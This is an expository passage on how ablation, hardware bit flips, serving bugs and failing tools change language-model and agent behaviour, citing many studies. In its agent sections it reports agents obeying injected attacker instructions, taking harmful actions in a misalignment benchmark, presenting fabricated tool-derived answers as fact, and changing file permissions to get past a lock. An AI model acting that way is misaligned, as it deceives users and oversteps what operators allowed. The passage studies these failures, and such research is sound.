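Deleting a layer removes all its heads and neurons, yet the effect can be small. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer except the first hardly worsened a model's predictions. Researchers had seen the same in image-recognition networks in 2016, but only in those whose layers add to a running total. This suggests that the architecture is part of the explanation, because the total still reaches the later layers when one layer is missing.

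In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. In the middle, swapping layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of some steps doesn't seem to matter much. Lad and colleagues suggest that many shallow paths through the network "vote" on the next token. If so, removing one path would do little harm even if no other part of the network changed its behaviour.

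Later work shows that these results depend heavily on the task. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models' summaries mostly stayed good, but removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and coding. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing critical layers cut mathematical performance by 60–80%, while the largest drops in factual recall were 10–30%.

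Long answers give small errors more chances to matter. If a deletion changed 5% of tokens at random, fewer than 1% of 100-token solutions would come out unchanged (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). But length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell substantially when Shrestha and colleagues removed layers near the middle of Llama and checked only the first token of its answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. In other models, removing some layers stopped them from tracking brackets correctly in computer code.

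Retraining only partly reversed the damage. After Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers, Llama's score on a set of mathematical word problems fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Training the damaged model on solutions written by the undamaged one raised the score to 51.5%.

Which layers seem expendable can also depend on the test. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares copying one layer's weights into another's place with exchanging the two layers, and finds that the two tests can disagree. For Qwen3-8B, the exchange test was a much safer guide to which layers to delete. Multiple-choice questions can make a model look especially robust. In *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), a model stayed competitive on such questions after losing up to 43.75% of its layers, but the last layers became essential when the prompt format changed.

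*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports on questions that models could originally answer both in their own words and by choosing from a list. After the researchers removed parts of the models, the models could answer 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones only by choosing from a list. Assuming that a damaged model still aims at the right answer would predict its behavior well on the multiple-choice version of these questions but poorly on the open version. A developer who tested the model only with multiple-choice questions would miss this loss.

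## Hardware and serving faults: how corrupted numbers spread

A hardware fault can affect any part of a network and replace a number with almost any other, whereas researchers who ablate part of a network choose both the part and the replacement value. Faults in the software that serves a model can do similar harm without changing the weights. Many of these faults have no effect that a user would notice, so a forecaster wants to know which ones matter and what the wrong answers will look like.

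### How numbers go wrong

A chip stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a small electrical state. A high-energy particle or a voltage fluctuation can flip it. Engineers call this a soft error because it doesn't damage the chip, which works normally again once a program rewrites the value. Other errors come from permanent defects, such as a worn circuit that keeps multiplying some numbers incorrectly.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits alongside the data. Usually, it can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but larger errors can go undetected. The check bits protect only stored data, so if a worn multiplier returns the wrong product, ECC preserves that wrong number without detecting the error.

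*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes of a hardware fault. The fault may leave the program's output unchanged, the hardware may correct it, or the hardware may detect it but be unable to correct it, which usually stops the program. In the fourth outcome, silent data corruption, the program finishes with a wrong result and no warning from the hardware.

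### One flipped bit in bfloat16

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent E, and seven give a fraction F, which is a whole number from 0 to 127. The stored value is

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

For 0.5, the sign bit is 0, E is 126 and F is 0. The table shows what happens when one of the 16 bits flips.

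| Bit that flips | Stored bits (sign, exponent, fraction) | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | About 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | About 2.7 × 10^−20 |
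| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | About 1.7 × 10^38 |

Nearly all weights lie between −2 and 2, where the highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping this bit to 1 adds 128 to E, which multiplies the number by 2^128. If the number was exactly 1, E becomes 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the result of undefined operations such as 0/0.

Another 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits, so the same fault is less extreme. It turns 0.5 into 32,768.

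### From one number to a wrong word

Suppose the running total for one token is a list of 4,096 numbers, each about 1 in size, and a float16 fault changes one of them to 32,768. Before each main step, the network normalises the list by dividing it by its root mean square, which the fault has raised from about 1 to about 32,768/√4,096 = 512. This shrinks the corrupted number to 64, but it also shrinks the others from about 1 to about 0.002. Normalisation has contained the huge value but nearly erased the information the network had computed about this token.

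If the corrupted number is 1.7 × 10^38, its square is too large even for 32-bit arithmetic and becomes infinity. In a typical implementation, dividing by the result turns the whole list into zeros. The corrupted number also stays in the running total, so the same thing happens in later layers.

Attention can then carry the damage to other tokens. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and weights it in proportion to e^score. If the damaged token scores 20 points higher than each of 1,000 others, it gets over 99.999% of the weight. If it scores far lower, it gets almost no weight and the harm may stay small. A NaN score is worse. To compute each weight, the head divides by the sum of e^score over all the tokens, so one NaN score makes every weight NaN.

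In the last step, the software chooses a token based on the scores. Suppose it always picks the highest score, and the right token leads by 1 point. An error that shrinks the lead to 0.7 doesn't change the choice, but an error that puts another token ahead does. The model then processes the wrong token as part of the text, even if the fault has gone.

Most bit flips don't spread this far. If a flip changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.504 and the input is 2, the weight's contribution rises from 1 to 1.008 in a sum that may have thousands of other terms.

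### Three ways to test a model with faults

Researchers measure these effects by deliberately introducing random faults, a method called fault injection. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit per run, either in a weight or in an intermediate value. They measured the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 tasks, running the models mostly in float16.

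In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a GPU's instructions work on. Some of these numbers are memory addresses, so a flip can crash the program as well as change a calculation.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each bit in the model's weights the same small chance of flipping, so one run could contain millions of errors. They then sorted the wrong answers by type.

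| Study | Faults in each run | Models | What the researchers counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang, Di and Li | One flip in a weight or intermediate value | Three main models, 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights | Correct answers |
| Chai and colleagues | One to eight flips in registers | Six models, 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights | Crashes and any change in the output tokens |
| Wen and colleagues | Each bit of the weights flips with a probability from 10^−12 to 10^−4 | Mathematics and coding models, about 1 to 8 billion weights | Correct answers and types of wrong answer |

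The studies' percentages measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them or to rank models across studies.

### Which bits matter

Based on the arithmetic, flips in the highest exponent bit should do most of the harm, and experiments support this. Without faults, Phi correctly answered 84.00% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test. When Huang, Di and Li flipped the highest exponent bit of an intermediate value while the model was reading the prompt, accuracy fell to 62.79%. Flipping any other bit left accuracy above 80%.

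If that one bit did all the damage, a flip at a random position would lower the score by (84.00 − 62.79)/16 ≈ 1.3 percentage points on average. The measured drop for random positions was 1.29 points. A forecaster who knew only this average would therefore miss that most flips are nearly harmless and about one in sixteen is serious.

Chai and colleagues found the same peak in 32-bit registers. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in about 24% of runs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, while flips in the low-order bits did so in less than 1% for every model. In one case they traced, a flip turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10^37, and the error passed into the next calculations. Crashes were spread much more evenly across bit positions.

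Recovery also depends on the number format. Huang, Di and Li found that models recovered best from flips in quantised integers, which have no exponent, followed by float16, 32-bit numbers and bfloat16. Two flips in the same weight were worse than one. Phi's average score across the 13 tasks was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two. The double flip is the more relevant case for memory with ECC, because ECC normally repairs single flips.

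### When and where a flip matters

The same flip can be harmless or harmful depending on when it happens. The table shows Phi's accuracy on BoolQ, which was 84.00% without faults.

| When the flip occurs | In an intermediate value | In a weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While the model reads the prompt | 82.71% | 81.67% |
| While it produces the first token of its answer | 79.35% | 83.11% |
| While it produces later tokens | 84.00% | 84.00% |

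Later flips don't matter here because the first token already contains the answer, but they can matter in longer answers. When Huang, Di and Li injected faults at different points in the solution to one mathematical problem, most points were safe, but faults at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suggest that these steps produce important tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation. In code generation, a damaged weight did more harm than a damaged intermediate value because the weight affects every later token.

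A forecaster who assumes that Phi still aims at the right answer with its usual competence would predict 84% accuracy for every cell of the table, and would never be wrong by more than 5 points. But the same prediction would be wrong by 21 points for a flip in the highest exponent bit. A forecaster who knows the number format can pick out that bit in advance. Neither can predict which questions the damaged model will get wrong without running a damaged copy.

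Predicting which parts are fragile is harder. In Huang, Di and Li's tests, bit flips in the last three or four layers did more harm than flips in earlier layers, probably because fewer steps remained to dilute the error. This dilution resembles self-repair after ablation, though much of it needs no backup part. Within the last layer, the step that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one was the most fragile, and a flip there lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 76.78%. The step that expands the list was the least fragile.

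Chai and colleagues also found that errors reaching the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens, changed the reply in over 18% of cases for the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with generally below 2% for normalisation steps. But in the larger Llama 3.2 model, the first layer was by far the most vulnerable, with an error rate close to 30%. A map of fragile layers based on one model and one kind of fault may therefore not apply to another.

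### Crashes and how often they happen

Averaged over the six models, 21.7% of Chai and colleagues' runs crashed or produced different text with one flip per run, and 85.6% did with eight. The eight-flip rate is almost exactly what we would expect if each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, since 1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 ≈ 0.859. So a forecaster could have predicted the result for eight flips from the result for one, without considering goals or mechanisms.

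Knowing the mechanism helps predict which kind of failure will occur. Bit flips in whole-number instructions mostly caused crashes, because programs use these instructions to calculate memory addresses. Bit flips in floating-point instructions, which do most of the network's arithmetic, caused 59% of the silent errors. A goal-level model can't account for the crashes, because no goal or belief would lead a chatbot to read an illegal memory address.

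Chai and colleagues also estimated each model's failure rate from the instructions it uses. They measured how often a flip in each type of instruction caused a failure, then weighted these rates by how often the model used that type. The estimates were within 24% of the measured rate for five models and 29.3% off for the sixth. They tended to be too high, which the researchers attribute to dependencies between instructions that the calculation ignores. This mechanistic method is useful for predicting how often something will go wrong, but it does not predict what the model will write when it does.

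### What the wrong answers look like

Wen and colleagues sorted wrong answers into four types: fluent but illogical reasoning, drift into another language, stopping too early, and strings of meaningless tokens. In mathematics, illogical reasoning dominated at the lowest error rates, language drift and early stopping appeared at intermediate rates, and meaningless tokens dominated at high rates. In code, illogical answers dominated up to an error rate of 10^−9, and beyond that every corrupted answer was meaningless.

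The number of flipped bits helps explain the error rate at which this change occurs. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. At an error rate of 10^−10, about 11 bits flip, and the chance that at least one is a highest exponent bit is about 50%. At 10^−9, about 112 bits flip, including 7 highest exponent bits on average, so at least one such flip is very likely. Not every such flip ruins the output, but this simple estimate roughly matches the range in which the models broke down.

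At low error rates, a goal-level model is still partly right. The AI writes a solution to the problem, as a less competent solver would, and a goal-level model with a lower assumed competence β may describe its mistakes quite well. At high error rates, nothing in the output suggests an attempt at the problem, so a goal-level model is useless. Wen and colleagues put the typical error rate between 10^−12 and 10^−11 for data-centre memory with ECC, at the low end of their range, and between 10^−6 and 10^−5 for hardware exposed to radiation.

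They also found that the table of token embeddings, which converts each input token into a list of numbers, withstood much higher error rates than the attention and neuron layers. They suggest this is because the network uses the table only once, to encode the input. Another possible reason is that the neuron layers contain most of the weights, so they receive more flips at the same error rate. A third is that any one prompt uses only the rows for its own tokens, so most flips in the table never enter the calculation.

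### What real defective chips do

All three studies assume that faults flip bits at random. Tung and colleagues tested a different kind of fault by simulating permanent defects in a data-centre GPU. They held one signal inside the chip at 0 or 1 while it ran small test programs, and examined about 600 million wrong values. Half had become zero. Only about 1% were infinity or NaN, so software that checks for these would miss most of the damage. Among the remaining values, fewer than 40% had just one flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped least often.

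Experiments with one random flip may therefore exaggerate the huge values that a worn chip produces and underestimate how many numbers it corrupts at once. In the simulated chip, a defect in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of its processor block's output. A fault that turns a value into zero resembles a small zero ablation, which networks often survive, but the results of ablating single heads are a poor guide to faults that zero most of a block's output.

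The field evidence comes mainly from training, where some calculations already happen twice and can be checked with little extra compute. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for 35 million GPU-hours. They confirmed 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training.

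All the incidents came from persistent defects that did not show up every time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced this fault to matrix multiplication and repeated the same calculation about 920,000 times. Every wrong result was a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The fault appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

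A forecaster can learn only a limited amount from running a damaged copy of a model. The copy can reproduce a changed weight exactly, but if a circuit fails intermittently, even the faulty chip may produce a different result next time. The best forecast is then a probability for each possible result. The chip's history helps in estimating these probabilities, because a GPU that has corrupted data once will probably do so again. One GPU passed every test after a restart, then failed again a month later.

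Standard tests often miss such chips. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults, and the tests caught two. All eight had passed earlier screening, which makes them unusually hard cases. On one machine, a single bit had flipped in memory, and ECC, which should have repaired it, reported no error.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Some of these may be the same devices. They found no relation between the number of errors ECC reported and silent corruption. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

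### Three faults in the software around Claude

A model can also give bad answers even when its weights and chips are undamaged. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping software faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | What users saw | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrouted requests | Worse answers, for some users repeatedly | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long texts |
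| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare |
| Missing tokens | Erratic quality, even for the same prompt | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration |

User complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the combined symptoms looked like random variation.

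The first fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A forecaster who assumed that Claude still aimed to be helpful would have been right that it would keep answering, but would not have predicted that the answers would get worse, or for whom. Someone who knew the routing rules could have predicted which users would be affected, because routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too.

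In the second case, no sensible goal explains a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. An engineer who knew that the software sometimes promoted unlikely tokens could have predicted foreign characters, because the model's vocabulary covers many languages and most of it is out of place in any given sentence. Predicting the particular character would have required knowing the details of the fault. After the odd token appeared, predicting from goals was useful again, since it implied that Claude would probably continue in English.

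The compiler bug was the hardest to find. When Claude writes, the software ranks the possible next tokens and draws one from the most probable. To save time, it used an approximate ranking method, which sometimes gave completely wrong results on Google's TPU chips. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers isolated it in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors, and they switched to an exact ranking method.

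A mechanistic forecaster could have predicted that this bug would do the most harm where the model is most certain. Suppose Claude is completing a sum and gives the right digit a probability of 0.97 and two wrong digits 0.02 and 0.01. If the bug removes the right digit, the software has to choose a wrong one, and it picks the likelier one two thirds of the time. If Claude is choosing between "big" and "large", losing either word hardly matters.

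A goal-level model that assumes lower competence predicts the opposite. In the formula for the mouse, slips are rarest when one option is much better than the rest. Someone who treated the faulty Claude as a slightly less competent Claude would have expected more mistakes on hard questions and had no reason to test it on easy sums.

### Tracing a fault back to its source

Mechanistic models seldom predict the particular wrong answer, but they explain it well afterwards, when an investigator can compare the faulty calculation with a fault-free one, step by step, to find where they first differ.

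A program often fails at a different point from where the fault began. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job that stopped because two lists had incompatible sizes. The code at that point was correct, but a faulty GPU had corrupted an earlier operation and caused the mismatch. Engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a software bug in such cases.

ByteDance finds the faulty chip by replaying the failed job, with the same data and order of operations, on two groups of GPUs. Healthy groups should produce results that match to the last bit. The first replay compares only the results that pass between major stages of the calculation, which narrows the search to a small group of GPUs. The second compares all of that group's intermediate results with those from a healthy group, and the first difference identifies the faulty chip. ByteDance has used this method on 40 incidents, and it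 cut diagnosis from days to under an hour.

The comparison has to happen in two stages because checking every operation made the job take almost eight times as long, while checking only the results that pass between GPUs added about 4%. On two faulty GPUs, detailed monitoring also reduced the error rate, probably because it changed the timing. As with the compiler bug, this could make the fault harder to detect.

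The pattern of errors can identify the faulty part of a chip. In one case, Lei and colleagues found wrong numbers at regular intervals in a large table of results, mostly in runs of four. They traced the errors to execution unit 94 of the GPU, whose matrix multiplication circuits gave wrong results even though its ordinary arithmetic was correct for the same inputs.

Replay needs a healthy machine for comparison. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a method that can find the layer containing a damaged weight, though not the weight itself, without a clean copy of the model. The method makes each layer's contribution slightly stronger or weaker and measures how the model's error changes. The change makes little difference in a healthy layer. If a layer contains a corrupted weight, strengthening that layer's contribution makes the answers much worse, and weakening it makes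 them better.

In one test, a single bit flip cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 61% to 3.2%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving usable answers. After the method found the damaged layer, Karamat and colleagues switched off that layer's contribution, and accuracy rose to 51%. Removing the whole layer did much less harm than leaving one bad number in it. However, they had chosen this flip for its large effect. A typical random flip would change the model's error much less, so its damage would be harder to locate.

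## Agents with damaged weights or failing tools

When a damaged chatbot gives a wrong answer, the fault has no further effect on that answer. An agent works in a loop with its tools, so it may notice an error and repair it. It may also do more harm, because it uses the same damaged weight in every later step. When the tools fail instead, the network is intact, but the information it receives is missing or false.

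### One damaged weight for a whole run

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks. More than 2,400 runs used intact weights. Before each remaining run, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, since error-correcting memory normally repairs single flips. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run, while the tools and surrounding software worked normally.

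The tasks came from three benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. In HomeBench, the model turns a request into commands for smart-home devices. In AgentDojo, it uses tools over several turns, and some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Agentic Misalignment gives the model an opportunity to choose a harmful action. Only AgentDojo gives the model later turns to correct a mistake. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the researchers also tested Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B on AgentDojo and Agentic Misalignment.

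### Malformed calls and token storms

Two kinds of failure were easy to see in AgentDojo. In a malformed tool call, the agent sends a request that doesn't fit the tool's format. In a token storm, the model repeats a single token until it reaches the turn's output limit. An agent "recovered" if it still completed the user's task.

| Model | Token storms | Recovered | Malformed calls | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
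| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Some agents recovered from malformed calls by noticing that the change they wanted had not happened and sending a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's stated format, found the mismatch and rewrote it. Both kinds of recovery fit the conditions under which the heating controller kept its goal: the error was visible, a correction was available, and enough of the network still worked to make the comparison.

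A token storm contains no action, so the agent gets no response to react to. AgentDojo's software then ends the run for lack of progress. The 0% recovery rate is therefore partly due to how the test works. If the software had cut off the repetition and prompted the agent again, some runs might have recovered, or the same damaged weight might have caused another storm.

Forecasting how often bit flips cause serious trouble requires knowing something about the model as well as the number format. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the highest exponent bit about one time in eight, so someone using only the format might expect serious trouble in about that share of runs. This is close to the rate of token storms for Qwen3.6-27B but far too high for Qwen3.8-27B.

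Rubey and colleagues attribute the malformed calls to the faults, but they report the frequency of these calls only for damaged models. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.0% of user tasks with intact weights and 57.0% with damaged ones, which would be surprising if the damage had caused so many malformed calls. The intact model probably also gets the format wrong quite often.

The study is also inconsistent about the 61.4%, describing it as a share of runs in one place and of tool calls in another. It can't be a share of runs if the success rate covers the same runs. Even if every run without a malformed call had succeeded, the overall success rate would be only 0.386 + 0.614 × 0.259 ≈ 54.5%, which is less than the reported 57.0%.

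The recovery rates are still useful, whatever caused the errors. For Qwen3.6-27B, runs with a malformed call succeeded about half as often as damaged runs in general (24.4% against 52.3%). For Granite4.1-30B, they succeeded about a ninth as often (3.3% against 28.4%). A forecaster shouldn't assume that an agent will repair its mistake just because it has another turn.

### Extra cost and fluent mistakes

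On HomeBench, the faults lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% and raised average output by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens per run. Recovery seems to explain little of the extra output, although Rubey and colleagues present the increase as necessary for recovery. In their own data, output rose by 38.0% across the three benchmarks, and runs with token storms, from which no agent recovered, accounted for 96.0% of that increase. All the other runs together raised output by only about 1.5%.

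An operator should therefore expect most damaged agents to produce about as much output as usual and a few to reach the output limit. On AgentDojo, where storms ended runs early, output rose by only 5.6% and the number of turns fell by 5.1%.

With some faults, the model still wrote fluently and issued valid commands, but they were the wrong ones. In the examples Rubey and colleagues give, an agent misread a number, changed a transaction without justification, or escalated a problem to the wrong place. They don't report how often this happened. These mistakes are harder to repair than malformed calls because the tool accepts the command and returns no error. Software that checks only a command's format would also miss them.

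### Harmful actions and injected instructions

A fault could also change how an agent behaves when an attacker tries to misuse it, or when a harmful action would serve the agent's purpose. The table compares intact and damaged models. The attack figures cover only tasks that the agent completed for the user both with and without the fault, which excludes agents too badly damaged to do anything.

| Model | Obeyed the attacker, intact → damaged | Took the harmful action, intact → damaged |
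| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

Harmful actions became more common in one model and slightly less common in the other two. These differences may be due to chance. The rates for intact models are all multiples of 1/18, which suggests there may have been as few as 18 intact runs per model. If so, the intact rate of 33.3% is 6 runs out of 18, and two more harmful runs would have given the intact model a higher rate than the damaged one. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

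Averages over random faults can also hide a dangerous one. The researchers took a fault in a single weight that had led Qwen3.6-27B to obey an attacker and replayed it across all the AgentDojo tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in tasks using the messaging service Slack. The agent remained as useful as before, completing 58.0% of user tasks compared with 56.0% when intact. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so it isn't typical.

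On average, damaged agents completed users' tasks and obeyed attackers about as often as before, so a forecaster who expected them to keep their usual aims would have done well. For the replayed fault, that forecast would have correctly predicted how the agent handled the user's task but not how it responded to the attacker. Assuming lower competence wouldn't have helped, because the agent was no worse at its main job. An engineer who tested only its usefulness would have put it back into service without discovering the change, because finding it required running the damaged copy against attacks.

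### Visible errors and plausible false data

Other researchers have left the model intact and broken its tools. Some failures are visible, as when a tool returns a message that a service is unavailable. In others, the tool returns a result in the expected format but with the wrong content.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks in which a tool could fail visibly or invisibly, and temporarily or permanently. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same record of a partly finished e-commerce task, except that the record ended with a correct result, an error message or a plausible false value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) put one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026)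 varied only the content that the faulty tool returned.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Visible error | Plausible false data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recovery from a temporary fault | 81% | 28% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recovery from a permanent fault | 38% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Completed tasks, range across models | 51–56% | 28–40% |
| Kraishan | Agent treated the result as a problem | 91% | 59% |
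| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact | 16% | 35% |

The studies used different measures, but in all of them agents handled visible errors better than hidden ones. Permanent faults were difficult even when visible, because the agent had to find another way to complete the task or recognise that there was none.

In the e-commerce tasks, the models succeeded 72–83% of the time when the tools returned correct values. When a tool returned a false value, they could have got the right one by calling it again, but they did this in only about 9% of runs. They completed 66% of the tasks when they noticed a problem and called the tool again, compared with 39% when they noticed but did not call it again. The most damaging false values were overly broad or narrow categories, after which only 14% of runs succeeded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category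 is hard to spot because it looks odd only in context.

In Kraishan's study, agents reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 59% in the table may be false alarms. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and only removing a tool clearly lowered recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. After a false value, 60.4% of runs ended in the expected state, but this measure covers only what the agent did to its environment, so the agent could still have told the user something false.

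Zhu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the hardware study. With intact weights, it completed 42.25% of their tasks when the tools worked and 4.75% when one returned false data. In AgentDojo, a damaged weight had reduced its success rate only from 56.0% to 52.3%. An undamaged model with one misleading tool can do far worse than a damaged model with working tools. The tasks differ, though, and the false data always affected a tool that the agent was using, whereas a random pair of bit flips often has no noticeable effect.

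This failure may come partly from following instructions. The standard prompt included a rule that agents must never replace a tool result with their own knowledge. A second prompt kept that rule but added a warning that tools might fail and instructions for handling failures. With the second prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 49.0% to 75.5% after temporary visible errors and from 5.75% to 27.75% after temporary hidden ones. The recovery figures in the table are for agents that received this second prompt and its warning.

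### Why false data can make an agent easier to predict

In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, an agent had to add up revenue, but a faulty tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported a total of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750. Someone who knew which rows were missing, and assumed that the agent was still trying to compute the total, could have predicted that exact number. As with the chess computer's misplaced bishop, false data makes the agent perform worse, but a goal-level model can sometimes predict its mistake precisely.

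When an error is visible, the agent can respond in more ways. It might try again, use another tool, admit failure or make something up, and the type of error helps predict which. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended with the agent failing honestly, for example by reporting that the data was unavailable. When a tool returned incomplete data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer.

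Kaynar and colleagues also told agents to report missing data and never to invent values. This reduced the rate of false answers from 15% to 6% when access was denied, but not when data was incomplete, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that has not detected that data is missing has no reason to apply the instruction.

False information doesn't explain every such mistake, because models often repeat a tool's false output even when they could answer correctly without the tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false search results, false summaries from another AI and false outputs from a program that runs code. The models repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases with search results, 40.1% with summaries and 35.5% with code outputs. The study's four GPT models solved 85–94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but on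 problems they could solve, they still reported the false output about half the time or more.

Two Qwen models showed their reasoning in full. Their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the runs where they then reported a false number from the code tool, and it mentioned the correct number in 64–73% of those runs. Across all the models, only 4.2% of final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user.

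The goal "give the right answer" fits these runs poorly, because the right answer was already in the text. "Report what the tool returned" fits better. As with the two goals in CoinRun, nobody can tell these apart while the tools work. But the models didn't repeat every number they received. When Yang and colleagues presented the same false outputs as coming from the user, six models adopted them in 1.8% of cases, compared with 40.2% when they came from the tool. The user condition also changed whether the model could call tools, so the source may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a forecaster needs to know how much an agent trusts a source as well as what the source contains.

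Looking inside the models isn't enough to predict what they will do either. Yang and colleagues trained probes that distinguished true from false code outputs almost perfectly in three models (AUC-ROC 0.993 to 1.000), yet the models often failed to reject the false outputs. The probes may have relied partly on simple clues, since half of the false numbers had the wrong sign. When the researchers strengthened the internal pattern associated with false outputs, the models generally adopted fewer of them, but the strongest setting made the models less accurate even with true outputs.

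### Does more reasoning help?

The findings seem to conflict on whether reasoning protects agents from bad data. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of runs ending in a false answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Yang and colleagues' search tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted false results in 57.7% of cases, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary version. But Kraishan found that reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and both groups recovered about equally often.

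Kraishan's measure of noticing may explain much of this. A judge read what the agent wrote after the tool result, so an agent that recognised a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing, even though it could still change its plan. The other two studies measured the final answer, which is more useful for forecasting what a user will receive.

### What recovery depends on

An agent can recover only if some effective action remains. In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues tested this with agents that needed a file they didn't have permission to read. DeepSeek-V4 completed 9.7% of the tasks when the researchers prevented it from changing the permission and 81.9% when they allowed the change. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved only from 0% to 4.2%. Like the damaged robots, an agent also has to be able to find the correction. Operators may not always want such repairs, since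 someone may have locked a file on purpose.

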